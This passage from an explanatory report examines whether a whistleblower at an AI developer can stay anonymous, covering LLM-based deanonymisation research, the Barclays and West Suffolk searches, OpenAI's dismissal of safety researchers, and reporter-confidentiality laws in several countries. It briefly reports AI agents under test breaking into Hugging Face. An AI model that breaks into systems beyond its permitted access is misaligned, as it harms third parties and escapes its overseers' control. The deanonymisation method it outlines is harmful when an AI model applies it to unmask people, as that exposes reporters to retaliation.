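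In a more controlled test, Lermen and colleagues tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts in a pool of about 89,000 from Hacker News. One language model summarised what each account revealed about its owner, and a search program picked the 100 accounts most similar to each profile. Other models then chose the best match and gave a confidence score. With the confidence threshold set so that 99 percent of its answers were right, the system found 45.1 percent of the matching accounts. An older method, which compared attributes such as employers and cities, found 0.1 percent.

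More text made users much easier to identify. In a separate test on film discussions, Lermen and colleagues tried to match each user's comments in one Reddit forum with the same user's comments in others. With 90 percent of its matches correct, the system found 3.1 percent of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more. A one-page letter to a regulator gives an investigator far less text to match than years of forum posts.

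Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these results may overstate the danger to people who try to hide, because users who link to their LinkedIn pages may not care much about anonymity. But the experiments used GPT-5.2 and other models that newer ones have since overtaken, so the danger may now be greater.

#### Six candidates instead of thousands

Identifying one account among 89,000 takes about 16.4 bits of information, while identifying one person among six takes about 2.6. The employer also has years of each suspect's emails and documents, many on the same subject as the report. A style clue that would be useless for finding one person among thousands of strangers can therefore help identify the reporter in a small team.

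Suppose that, judging by writing style alone, the engineer is twice as likely as any of her colleagues to have written the report. With the invented weights from the earlier example, her share of the suspicion rises from 69 to 82 percent, and the effective set size falls from 2.8 to about 2.

The method that worked on Hacker News is much weaker among colleagues. Lermen and colleagues' system relied mostly on what people wrote about, and all six people on the project write about the same tests, model and software. The system would have to rely more on writing style. Lermen and colleagues did not test groups of close coworkers, so their accuracy figures do not show how well the method would work on the engineer's team.

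A comparison among six people can also fail because none of them wrote the report. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the share of a program's answers that are right:

precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the probability that the author is among the candidates. If the author is among them, the program names the right person with probability T and a wrong one with probability W. If not, it names someone with probability F. With invented values of 0.7 for T, 0.1 for W and 0.3 for F, a company that is 80 percent sure the author is on its list would expect 80 percent of the names the program gives to be right. If the true probability is only 30 percent, because the analyst had told many others about the test, 47 percent will be right. The program works the same way in both cases, so a manager who overestimates the chance that the author is on the list will also overestimate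 the chance that the program has named the right person.

#### Does rewriting help?

The engineer could ask a language model to rewrite her letter, which should hide some of her writing habits. Lermen and colleagues cite work by Staab and colleagues in which language models anonymised text while keeping it useful. They also cite studies by Xin and colleagues and by Krčo and colleagues, which found that the remaining details could still reveal personal attributes after obvious identifiers were removed. None of this work measures how well rewriting protects one of six colleagues. Rewriting probably helps if the employer compares writing styles, but does little if an investigator asks who knew the facts.

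Rewriting can also leave a trace. Staff at an AI developer are likely to use their employer's model, and if the company records prompts, it would have the engineer's draft. She could avoid this by using a program that runs on her own computer, without a connection to the company.

### Why developers monitor, and why innocent people fall under suspicion

AI developers have reasons for monitoring that are unrelated to safety reports. A trained model is a set of files, and a competitor or foreign government that copied them could use the model without paying to develop it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, warned that the intelligence services of countries such as China might be able to get into the company's systems, according to a Digital Trends article about a hack of OpenAI's messaging system. Without access logs, a developer would struggle to discover such a theft or work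 out what the thief had taken.

But a log shows only that an account opened a file, so its owner could have passed on the contents. Five of the six people who printed Winner's document had not leaked it. Without the emails, the print records would have made all six equally suspect.

Logs can also miss the reporter. If the engineer had heard about the monitoring test in conversation and never opened the results, the log would list only people who had not reported anything. One of them might have opened the file that evening to prepare for the next day's work. An employer that treated the log as a complete list of suspects would investigate these people and overlook the engineer.

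Colleagues can suspect one another even without a log. Halet told the investigating judge that the mood at work had been difficult after the 2012 broadcast, and that he had thought the source was on his own team. He contacted Perrin partly to help the journalist's inquiry and partly to learn the source's name and give it to his boss. Perrin refused to name the source, Deltour, who had left the firm nineteen months before the broadcast.

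## What happens when an employer tries to unmask a reporter?

Two of the best-documented attempts to unmask a reporter failed, and each harmed the employer more than the letter that prompted it. Regulators fined both Barclays, a British bank, and its chief executive. At West Suffolk Hospital in eastern England, managers accused a doctor who probably had nothing to do with the letter.

### Barclays: the chief executive and the envelope

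On 21 June 2016 a Barclays board member received a letter from "John Q. Public", who claimed to represent a long-term shareholder. The writer raised concerns about a senior manager the bank had recently hired, and about how the chief executive, Jes Staley, had dealt with those concerns at a previous employer. Three days later the bank's New York office received a second anonymous letter with similar complaints. Its writers said they worked for Barclays.

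The *Final Notice* (2018), which sets out the case against Staley by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes what he did next. He believed a former colleague outside the bank had written the letters out of malice. On 28 June he told the bank's security department to find the author of the first one. He left the second alone because the whistleblowing policy covered employees. The next day senior colleagues, including the head of compliance, advised him to stop, and he did.

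On 8 July the compliance department told Staley that the allegations about the hiring process looked unsubstantiated and that it would not try to identify the authors in these circumstances. He took this to mean the first letter no longer counted as a whistleblowing report. Three days later he told the security department he had clearance to resume the search. An employee in the United States passed the envelope to outside contacts, who found out when and where someone had bought the postage and how much it cost. The security department then tried to get video of the purchase. On 3 August it told Staley it could not get the footage and had not identified the author.

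The board found out in January 2017 because somebody reported Staley's own conduct, according to KYC360's *New Lessons from the Barclays Whistleblowing Case* (2019). In May 2018 the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined him a combined £642,430, about 14 percent of his annual pay. WealthBriefing reported that Barclays also took back £500,000 of his bonus. In December 2018 New York's Department of Financial Services fined the bank $15 million.

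The UK regulators faulted Staley regardless of whether the letters were true. As a subject of the first letter and a key witness, he had a conflict of interest and should have kept his distance. He should also have explicitly asked the compliance department whether he could resume the search. The FCA added that he could not treat the two letters separately. Because they made similar allegations, a search for the first author might have led him to whoever wrote the second, who he knew might be employees.

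New York's regulator put more of the blame on the people around Staley. It found that several senior managers had failed to apply the bank's whistleblowing policies, according to Orrick's *NYDFS fines international bank $15 million after whistleblower investigation* (2018). KYC360 reports that Staley's chief of staff had heard the advice of 29 June but did not object when the search resumed. The bank required its staff to take annual whistleblowing training but exempted its most senior managers and directors.

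The regulators did not rule out all attempts by an employer to identify an anonymous author. Barclays' policy allowed such attempts if investigators found the allegations false and malicious. According to a Bank of England statement, the UK regulators found a lack of due skill, care and diligence, but no lack of integrity. They relied on conduct rules for senior bankers, which do not apply to AI developers.

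### West Suffolk: fingerprints from the doctors

In November 2017, an anaesthetist at West Suffolk Hospital who had back pain injected himself with medication while responsible for an anaesthetised patient. Managers learned of this in March 2018 and let him continue his normal duties, although several senior anaesthetists objected. In October 2018, the husband of a patient who had died received an unsigned letter from "Operating Theatre Staff". The writer blamed the same anaesthetist for giving the patient the wrong fluid and alleged that the hospital had covered up the earlier incident. An inquest later confirmed that the anaesthetist was not personally responsible for the fluid error.

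In *West Suffolk Review*, an independent review commissioned by the National Health Service, Outram (2021) reconstructed the search for the anonymous writer. Executives at the hospital's trust assumed that the writer had found the husband's address in the patient's electronic record. The access log showed that 201 staff had opened it. The executives cut the list to 131, by a process that Outram calls opaque, and asked all of them in writing why they had opened the record. Some were doctors who had treated the patient and could not believe that they had to justify reading her notes.

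The executives then cut the list from 131 to seven. They looked for people who had no obvious reason to open the record, knew about the issues in the letter, or had been mentioned in someone else's explanation. Nobody could tell Outram how they had applied these tests. The log was also the wrong starting point, because the author might never have appeared in it. The address was on paper records and labels, and some computers in the operating theatres did not require a personal login.

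Five of the seven suspects were consultants, the most senior grade of doctor. The trust asked all seven for fingerprints and handwriting samples. One consultant gave fingerprints and came off the list, but the other six suspects refused. The trust warned them that it might treat an unexplained refusal as a sign that they had helped write the letter. Three of the four consultants still on the list had drawn suspicion by openly raising concerns about the self-injection, as the engineer had by questioning the missing test result at a meeting.

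A handwriting expert compared samples from five suspects with the envelope. He found it "more likely than not" that one of them had written it, which was the second-weakest of the five levels on his scale. The trust had not told him that 131 people had been on its list.

This omission could change the result completely. Suppose all the candidates were equally suspect beforehand, and the similarities were five times as likely if that suspect wrote the envelope as if somebody else did. The probability that the suspect wrote it would be 5/9, or 56 percent, with five candidates, but 5/135, or about 4 percent, with 131. The factor of five is invented, but any handwriting match leaves more doubt when more people could have written the letter.

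In 2019 the trust accused one of the suspects, whom Outram calls Dr C, of sending the letter. The year before, Dr C had written in confidence to the trust's chair about the self-injection. Without asking her, the chair forwarded her email to the chief executive, who used a meeting about it to raise complaints about her conduct. Those complaints led to a disciplinary case in March 2019, and the trust later added the accusation about the letter. The trust dropped the case after about 20 months. Outram did not try to identify the letter's author but does not believe it was Dr C.

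In January 2020 the Care Quality Commission, which inspects English hospitals, lowered West Suffolk NHS Foundation Trust's leadership rating from "outstanding" to "requires improvement". No regulator fined the trust. Outram concluded in a review that the search had been disproportionate, flawed and intimidating, and that the executives had never asked why someone had felt the need to write anonymously. In response, the trust apologised to the staff and families affected.

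### Asking a court for the name

An employer that cannot identify a critic may be able to sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order a website to hand over the account details. In Glassdoor v. Superior Court (2017), the mobile games company Machine Zone sued over an anonymous review on Glassdoor, a site where employees rate their employers. It claimed the reviewer had broken a confidentiality agreement. The trial court ordered Glassdoor to identify the reviewer, but a California appeal court overturned the order because Machine Zone had not produced enough evidence that the review revealed anything confidential.

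Other American courts apply similar tests. In Dendrite v. Doe (2001), a New Jersey appeals court said that a company must try to notify the anonymous writer, specify the statements it objects to and produce evidence for its claim. The judge then weighs the strength of the claim and the need for the name against the writer's right to speak anonymously. Dendrite, a software company, did not get the name because it had not shown that the messages harmed it.

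These tests might protect the engineer less well than they protected the reviewer. Her employer could easily show that the monitoring test result was confidential, although it would still have to persuade the court that she had no right to give it to a regulator. A court can also protect only a name that the employer does not already know, and with six suspects, the company might be able to identify her without suing.

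### OpenAI: a leak or part of the job?

OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, became public on 1 October 2026. They were not anonymous reporters. They say they dealt openly with outside safety groups as part of their work, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. The dispute is relevant because an employer can treat a conversation as a leak even when the employee regards it as safety work.

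In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. Balesni was working on commitments between companies to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and Wang was a program manager on the safety team. Each has described the reason OpenAI gave for dismissing them.

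| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he had communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting; she opened the message by mistake and told the executive within minutes |

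OpenAI told journalists that its investigation had found a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. An internal memo stated that the dismissals were not about raising safety concerns, and that the company does not dismiss people for doing so. But Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not directly answer questions about which policies the three had broken. The company also has not disclosed what information they allegedly mishandled.

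On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied leaking concerns about the company's newest models to The Information, a news outlet, and warned that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access. OpenAI replied the next day that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). As of 11 October, Bot Mutiny knew of no outside review that had tested either account.

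In a letter of 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) had already questioned how much the auditors could see, citing reporting and research suggesting that OpenAI might have limited the independent audit. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argued with two co-authors that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then dismissed people for allegedly doing so. Koch founded AIWI, which supports whistleblowers in AI. The argument is fair if the researchers' account is complete, but much weaker if OpenAI found serious violations unrelated to METR.

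Whether a message is a leak depends on what the sender had permission to share, with whom, and who could give that permission. To judge Korbak's case, an outsider would need to see his instructions, the messages he sent to METR, and how OpenAI had treated similar messages from other staff. The researchers' letter describes policies that "were being developed in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation. If the rules were that unsettled, Korbak could have believed he was following them while his managers believed he was not.

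OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* (Riley, 2026). Aschenbrenner later said he lost his job after sharing a safety document with outside researchers.

A dispute like this could remove the protection the engineer gets from regular contact with a regulator. Her employer might be unable to prove that she mentioned the monitoring test in a call with the regulator, but it would not need that proof if it could dismiss her for how she handled the calls. Written permission stating what she may discuss would make such a dismissal harder.

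### Retaliation, and its effect on later reports

Being identified increases a reporter's risk of retaliation, but estimates vary widely. The US Merit Systems Protection Board surveyed federal employees in 1992 and 2010. Both times, about a third of the reporters who thought they had been identified said they had then faced threats or reprisals. Beri and Baker's rate of 57 to 67 percent is much higher, but it comes from famous cases. Neither figure transfers easily to an AI developer, where staff may have less job security than federal employees and valuable company shares to lose.

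A survey of reporters also misses people whom an employer suspects by mistake. West Suffolk shows that they can suffer too. Outram interviewed all seven suspects about fifteen months after the search. Six were still distressed and angry, though at most a few of them could have written the letter and possibly none did. Dr C was on sick leave with stress for two months in 2018 and again from March to September 2019.

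It is harder to tell whether a search for one reporter discourages others, because an employer cannot count the reports that people decide against making. If fewer reports arrive after a search, staff may be afraid, or there may be less to report. At West Suffolk, the inspectors who visited in autumn 2019 heard that some staff were afraid to raise concerns. But those staff had also seen what happened to Dr C when she complained under her own name, so the search for the anonymous author may not have been the only cause of their fear.

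Both searches prompted people to report the search itself. Someone told the Barclays board about Staley, and West Suffolk staff contacted a national NHS body in the summer of 2019. Later, 32 people wrote to Outram's confidential inbox, though some feared that what they told her would damage their careers. Fear of the employer may therefore stop some reports and send others outside the organisation. If the engineer's company searched for her, the other five people on the project might say nothing to their managers the next time a test went wrong, and one of them might write to the regulator instead.

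### When the leak is a real breach

The best defence of unmasking is that some leaks do serious harm, and an employer cannot stop them without finding out who is responsible. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* accepts that executives have reason to fear staff releasing trade secrets "under the guise of whistleblowing". At an AI developer, someone could leak a copy of the model. If the employer dropped every inquiry when the suspect mentioned safety, thieves could easily escape investigation by claiming a safety concern.

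People accused in an anonymous letter deserve protection too. Staley thought the letter's author was trying to "assassinate" a colleague's character, and he wanted to defend that colleague. The West Suffolk letter wrongly blamed a doctor for an error, and its author may have taken a grieving husband's address from a medical record. A hospital would have good reason to investigate that.

But neither employer needed the author's name to find out whether the allegations were true. While Staley was trying to trace the envelope, the Barclays compliance department was investigating the hiring process. By mid-September 2016 it had essentially finished, and it cleared the people concerned without knowing who had accused them.

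The engineer's company could investigate the missing monitoring test in the same way. When the regulator's letter arrives, the company's lawyers should give it to someone outside the project, because the complaint involves the project lead. The investigator would collect every test of that type from the period and all drafts of the safety report. The investigator would then ask everyone who worked on the report the same questions about why the company included or omitted each result, but would not ask who contacted the regulator or record anyone's guesses.

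If separate evidence points to a breach, such as a large download to an unknown address, other staff should investigate it. They should first establish what left the company, where it went and whether more is at risk. If an unknown party has a copy of the model, that could justify an urgent search for the person who took it. A letter to a regulator about a single test is much less dangerous, and finding its author would not undo any harm it did.

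This separation works only if the company maintains it. At West Suffolk, a non-executive director ordered an inquiry into how the chief executive had treated Dr C, but its scope also covered the executives' complaints about her conduct. Those complaints became the basis for the disciplinary case against her. The law firm Mayer Brown (2019) lists confidential treatment, protection from retaliation and appropriate oversight among the elements of a sound whistleblowing programme. In the engineer's case, confidential treatment should mean that the project lead never sees the interview notes. Only six people are on the project, so he could probably work out who had said what.

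A company that decides to search for a reporter should get approval from someone the report does not criticise, and keep a record of the decision. UK regulators imposed similar oversight on Barclays, which had to tell them each year until the end of 2020 about any attempt to identify an anonymous reporter. At West Suffolk, most of the non-executive directors learned about the fingerprint requests from the national press.

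## Who is legally bound to keep a reporter's identity secret?

In most countries, the law requires the people who receive or handle a report to keep the reporter's identity secret, but it rarely stops an employer from working out who sent the report. When Jes Staley searched for the author of the Barclays letter, he broke conduct rules for senior bankers, but no general British law prohibited the search. Japan has banned such searches since 1 December 2026, though the ban carries no penalty of its own.

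| Law | Who must keep the secret | What information it covers | Main exceptions | Penalty for revealing it | Is searching for the reporter banned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Whistleblower Directive, Article 16 | Staff who handle reports, in companies and authorities | The name, and anything from which someone could deduce it | Consent; a legal duty to disclose in an official investigation or court case | Each member state sets its own | Not expressly |
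| US Securities Exchange Act, section 21F(h)(2) | The securities regulator and agencies it shares reports with | Anything that could reasonably be expected to reveal the reporter | Public proceedings; criminal investigations | None in the section itself | No |
| Australia's Corporations Act | Anyone who learned the information because of the report | The name, and anything likely to lead to it | Consent; certain authorities; legal advice; necessary inquiries made with care | Up to six months in prison, or a fine | No |
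| UK Employment Rights Act | Nobody in general | None | None needed | None | No |
| Japan's Whistleblower Protection Act | Report handlers whom the company has designated | Information that singles out one person | "Just cause" | A fine of up to ¥300,000 | Yes, but without a penalty |

### Europe and the AI Act

Article 16 of the EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, lets only authorised staff know who made a report, unless the reporter explicitly agrees to wider disclosure. It also covers information from which someone could indirectly deduce the reporter's identity. This matters for the engineer because a colleague could expose her without naming her, for example by repeating that the reporter was at the weekly meeting.

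A directive requires member states to pass their own laws, so penalties vary. In France, revealing a reporter's identity can lead to two years in prison and a €30,000 fine. Spain also punishes attempts to reveal who sent an anonymous report, even if they fail.

The Directive has covered reports of AI Act violations since 2 August 2026. Until then, Pingen explains, protection against retaliation did not automatically apply to such reports, and people who used the AI Office's reporting tool had to rely mainly on its confidentiality. The AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on the same day, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These rules require developers of the most advanced models to address risks, including loss of control.

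The engineer would still need reasonable grounds to believe that her company had broken the Act. Leaving a test out of a public report does not necessarily break the Act. Her case would be stronger if the company had also left the test out of the risk assessment it must give the AI Office.

The Directive is addressed to member states, and the AI Office is an EU body, so its officials' duty of secrecy comes mainly from EU rules on professional secrecy and data protection. People who report to EU bodies still get the Directive's protection against retaliation.

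### The United States

Section 21F(h)(2) generally requires the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, to keep a reporter's identity confidential. The SEC may pass a report to prosecutors and other regulators, who must generally keep the identity confidential too. The section does not bind the employer, and it applies only to possible violations of securities law. The engineer could therefore use it if her company had misled investors about the model's safety, but probably not if it had misled only the public. She could file anonymously, but she would need a lawyer to do so if she wanted to claim a reward.

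Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the audit committee of a listed company (the directors who oversee its accounts) must give employees a way to raise concerns about accounting or auditing confidentially and anonymously. The rule does not forbid managers to work out who raised a concern. It also does not apply to privately held AI developers, and an omitted safety test is not usually an accounting matter.

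The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would fit the engineer's case better. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, explain that it would protect reports about a "substantial and specific" danger from AI even if the company had broken no law. The bill covers reports to the government or to someone inside the company, but not to the press or watchdog groups.

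But the bill would protect the reporter's job without protecting her identity. Bullock and Arnold count it as an advantage that a company could comply simply by not retaliating. The company could therefore try to find out who wrote a report, as long as it did not punish her. When they wrote in mid-2025, it was unclear whether the bill would pass, and it will lapse if it has not become law when the current Congress ends in January 2027. California's SB 53 is already law and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

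### Australia and the United Kingdom

Australia's Corporations Act binds more people than the American rules do, since it covers anyone who learned the identifying information directly or indirectly because of the report. If the project lead hears about the report from a company investigator, guesses that the engineer wrote it and tells a colleague, he could arguably be committing an offence, even though nobody appointed him to handle reports. The offence requires disclosure, so it does not apply if he keeps the guess to himself.

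The Australian law also covers reports about dangers to the public, even when no crime is involved. To qualify, the engineer would have to report to a recipient the law recognises, such as a senior manager, a lawyer or the corporate regulator.

The UK has no equivalent duty. The Employment Rights Act protects workers from punishment for reporting health and safety dangers or their concealment, but it does not require the recipient to keep the worker's name secret. A reporter must therefore rely on other law. She may be able to sue for breach of confidence if a manager promises confidentiality and breaks the promise. Data-protection law limits whom the company can tell, and banks must follow additional rules from their regulators. These protections do not amount to a general ban on trying to identify her.

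### Japan's ban on looking for the reporter

Japan's parliament passed the ban in June 2025 as part of amendments to the Whistleblower Protection Act. The Consumer Affairs Agency, which administers the Act, had surveyed workers about what they would do if they saw a serious violation. Among those who would go to their employer first, 62.6 percent wanted to report anonymously. Of these, 57.4 percent feared that their employer would treat them badly if they gave their names, according to a government panel report (Cabinet Office, 2025).

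Under the new Article 11-3 of Japan's *Whistleblower Protection Act* (2004), a business must not, "without justifiable grounds", demand to know who a reporter is or do anything else to identify her. The quoted wording is from Japanese Law Translation's unofficial English translation, which includes the 2025 amendments. The ban applies to companies of any size, whether the report went to the company, an authority or an outsider such as a journalist. Abe, Johns and Fukazawa (2025), in *Key Upcoming Changes to Japan's Whistleblower Protection Act*, call the prohibited conduct "whistleblower hunting".

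According to *公益通報ハンドブック*, the Consumer Affairs Agency's handbook on the Act, the ban on searching for a reporter also protects those who do not qualify for the Act's other protections. The Act protects a worker from retaliation for writing to an authority if she has reasonable grounds for her allegation. If she signs the letter with her name and address and sets out her reasons, she only has to believe the allegation. An anonymous reporter therefore needs better evidence to qualify.

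#### What counts as a justified search?

The government's guidelines for companies, revised on 31 March 2026, require them to prevent unjustified searches for a reporter's identity and to discipline staff who carry them out, but do not define "justifiable grounds" for a search. The agency's handbook describes the exception as very limited and gives one example, an anonymous report so unclear that the company cannot investigate or correct the problem without knowing the circumstances in which the reporter saw it. In that case, a designated handler, who is under a criminal duty of secrecy, may ask questions whose answers could identify the reporter.

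In the engineer's case, a handler who could not find the monitoring test might ask her through a secure inbox how she learned of it. The example would not cover a project lead who put the same question to all six people. It would also be hard to apply to a search of the access log, or to the fingerprints that West Suffolk Hospital requested, because the purpose of both would be to find the author rather than to understand the report.

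The Act excludes reports made for a wrongful purpose, such as harming someone, so a company might argue that the author was malicious. According to the handbook, though, resentment of the employer or a wish for a stronger bargaining position does not make a purpose wrongful if the reporter also has a legitimate one. An employer as sure of the author's malice as Staley was would probably break the law by searching for the author if it was mistaken.

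#### How strong is the ban?

Breaking Japan's ban on unjustified searches for a reporter's identity is not a crime (Gunasekara, 2025, *Amendments to the Whistleblower law in Japan create new obligations*). The Consumer Affairs Agency can recommend that a company improve its system for preventing searches, and can publicly name a larger company that ignores the recommendation. The reporter can seek mediation or go to court. Companies must also tell employees what they do to prevent attempts at identification (Baker McKenzie, 2026), so staff can at least cite those measures if a manager starts asking questions. Courts have not yet clarified the ban because it is so new.

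The criminal duty of secrecy binds only the handlers the company has designated. Companies with 300 or fewer workers need only try to designate one, so a small AI start-up might have nobody under this duty. According to a draft of the official commentary on the guidelines (Cabinet Office, 2026), ordinary managers who receive a report are not necessarily under it either. Companies' internal rules should still forbid these managers from passing on the reporter's identity.

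The duty is also narrow. It covers only information that points to one person and excludes everyone else, because a criminal offence has to be clearly defined. In the handbook's example, a company's general affairs department has only one man. If a handler reveals that a man in general affairs made the report, anyone who knows the department can identify him, so the handler has broken the duty. A handler who reveals that one of six people made the report has not committed the offence, even if one of the six is much more likely than the others to have made it.

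A careless handler can also give workers grounds to go to the press. A worker may do so if she has reasonable grounds to believe both that a violation has occurred and that the company would leak her identity. The handbook gives the example of a company whose hotline once told all its staff who had made a report and never fixed the problem. For some companies, losing the chance to handle a report privately may matter more than a ¥300,000 fine.

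#### Does the Act cover AI safety?

All these protections apply only if the report concerns a crime or another punishable violation under one of 509 listed laws, or conduct that could eventually lead to a penalty under one of them. A dangerous test result alone does not qualify. The list includes laws on misleading advertising and on investments, so the engineer might argue that the incomplete safety report deceived customers or investors.

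Japan's AI law, passed in 2025, has no penalties, but Nippon.com reported on 27 November 2026 that Japan is set to add them (*Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*). If the revised law punishes developers for hiding test results, and the government adds it to the list, the engineer's report could clearly fall under the Act.

### When can someone lawfully reveal the name?

Courts are the most common exception. Under the EU Directive, a recipient may reveal a reporter's identity if the law requires it for an official investigation or court case and the disclosure is necessary and proportionate. The authority must normally warn the reporter first and explain its reasons in writing, unless the warning would endanger the case. An Australian court can require the name if it considers this necessary in the interests of justice. A British court can order a third party involved in someone's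 wrongdoing, even innocently, to reveal who was responsible. An employer could seek such an order by arguing that the reporter broke her duty of confidentiality.

#### The accused person's defence

A person accused of wrongdoing needs to be able to challenge the evidence. The EU exception mentions the rights of the defence, and the SEC may have to identify a reporter to a defendant once it brings public proceedings.

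How much the accused needs to know depends on the evidence against him. If the regulator has the results file and both drafts of the safety report, the project lead can dispute those documents without knowing who mentioned them first. But if the case depends on his remark that the run was faulty, and only the engineer is willing to testify that he said it, the project lead has a much stronger claim to know who she is and to question her. A reporter can therefore protect her identity by pointing the regulator to documents it can obtain for itself.

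#### Requests for personal data

European data-protection law gives people a right to see the personal data an organisation holds about them, along with any available information about where the data came from. A project lead named in a report could use this right to ask a regulator or his own company for a copy of his data.

The right has limits. An organisation does not have to hand over a copy if doing so would harm the rights of others, and the Directive's preamble encourages member states to restrict access where someone might use it to identify a reporter. The UK has a similar rule for information that would identify another person as the source. In the United States, section 21F(h)(2) exempts identifying information from freedom-of-information requests to the SEC. But someone still has to decide what to remove from the file. If an official deletes the engineer's name but leaves in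 her account of the weekly meeting, the project lead will recognise her.

The engineer can use the same right herself. If she suspects her employer has investigated her, she can request the data it holds on her, which might include a list of suspects or notes about her file access. The employer may withhold some of this data, such as legal advice, and a request made too soon could draw attention to her.

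### If the first question gives her away

Suppose an investigator asks the company why the safety report omits the monitoring test, and the project lead immediately suspects the engineer was the source. Whether anyone has broken a duty of confidentiality depends on where this happens and who asked.

In the EU, the engineer can reasonably argue that the question itself revealed information from which her identity could be deduced. A national authority could answer that it had to investigate and could not do so without mentioning the test. It would then need to explain why a broader request, such as one for all tests of that type, would not have worked. A handler inside the company is in a weaker position, because the exception covers official investigations and court cases but not internal ones. On a strict reading, the handler would need the engineer's explicit consent before asking. But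 the Directive also requires companies to follow up reports diligently, and it does not specify how few people must know a fact for it to count as identifying.

Australian law deals with this conflict more directly. An investigator may reveal information that could lead to the reporter, though not her name, if this is reasonably necessary for the investigation and they take all reasonable steps to reduce the risk of identification. An investigator who asks about the monitoring test in the first email might fail this standard if a general request would have produced the same file. If they tried the general request first and got nothing, asking about the test would probably be lawful.

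The SEC's duty depends on what its staff could reasonably expect to reveal the reporter's identity. They may know that only six people had clearance, but they are unlikely to know what the engineer asked at a meeting. Even if they were careless, section 21F(h)(2) gives her no express right to compensation. In the UK, the question would break no general duty of secrecy, although it might break a specific promise.

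In Japan, the handler's question would not be a crime, because six people could still have written the report. But the company could break the ban on searching for a reporter if the project lead then asks the security team who opened the results file in order to find out who complained. If he recognises the engineer because he remembers her question, he has done nothing to identify her, and none of the five regimes prohibits recognising someone.

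A search can also have more than one purpose. AI developers have good reason to review access logs for signs of theft, and a security team may come across the engineer's name while doing so. The Japanese ban covers only acts whose purpose is to identify a reporter, so a company could describe its search as a security review. To challenge that, the engineer would need evidence such as an email in which the project lead asks who wrote to the regulator, or records showing that the review began the day after the regulator's letter and covered only six accounts.

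### How could she prove that the employer knew?

If secrecy fails, the engineer has to rely on the ban on retaliation. The ban usually protects her only if the employer acted because of her report, so somebody involved must at least have suspected she made it. Employers rarely put that motive in writing. The Japanese panel observed that a worker cannot prove an employer's motive directly, and that the employer often gives another reason and holds most of the evidence.

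Anonymity makes it harder for an engineer to get help from a court. A company that receives an unsigned letter can plausibly claim that it never knew who wrote it, and the more carefully she hid her identity, the more believable that claim is. She also has to prove that she made the report, so she must give up whatever anonymity she has left before she can go to court.

The laws ease this burden to different degrees:

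- **EU:** If she shows that she reported and then suffered harm, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had proper grounds.
- **United States:** Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, she can rely on evidence that the employer suspected her, and does not need to prove that it was certain. But this covers mainly reports about fraud and securities violations.
- **Australia:** The law forbids harming someone out of a belief or suspicion that they "may have made" a report. This also protects the analyst if the company suspects the wrong person.
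- **UK:** If the employer cannot justify its treatment of her, an employment tribunal may infer that the report was the reason, but it does not have to.
- **Japan:** The court presumes retaliation if the employer dismisses or disciplines her within a year.

In Japan, the year normally starts on the day of the report. If the report went to an authority or an outsider and the employer acted after learning of it, the year starts when the employer found out. The panel's report records a concern that reporters might sometimes struggle to prove this later date. The final wording seems to let a reporter who cannot prove it count from the day she sent the report, but this will not help her if the company acts more than a year after that day.

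The Japanese presumption also leaves out transfers and harassment. The Act forbids both as retaliation, but the worker has to prove that they were retaliation. Employers had argued that they routinely move staff between jobs and that unhappy workers could use a report to block a transfer. Some members of the panel proposed a compromise for people who first tell a manager and later go to an authority, since the employer can then easily guess who made the second report. The engineer is in this situation, but the amendments did not adopt the compromise. The presumption does not apply if her company leaves her off the next project without formally disciplining her.

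She would then have to rely on circumstantial evidence. Suppose the company drops her and the analyst from the next project and keeps the other four. If it had picked two of the six at random, the chance of choosing the two who had raised the missing test would be 1 in 15. A court might find this suspicious, but the company could reply that it kept the other four for their skills, or that the two it dropped had been difficult to work with.

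That last reply could help her, because she and the analyst both objected openly. In Japan and the UK, telling a manager about a violation can itself count as a protected report if it conveys enough information about the problem. If her question at the meeting was specific enough, she could base her claim on it without admitting that she wrote to the regulator. The project lead would find it hard to deny knowing about the question, since he answered it in front of the team.

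## What can a lawyer or other intermediary do for an anonymous reporter?

An intermediary passes a report to the recipient so that the reporter does not have to deal with the recipient directly. If the engineer hires a lawyer, the lawyer writes and signs the letter to the regulator, and the regulator sends its questions to the lawyer's office. Nonprofits and journalists can play a similar role. How well any of them protects her depends on what they learn and whether a court can make them reveal it. No intermediary can change the fact that only six people knew about the monitoring test.

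### Reporting to the SEC through a lawyer

The SEC, the US securities regulator, has unusually detailed rules for reports of this kind. It pays rewards for information that leads to large penalties, so it needs a way to pay somebody whose name it did not know when the report arrived. Rule 21F-9(c), in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures for submitting original information* (2024), gives most of the work to the reporter's lawyer:

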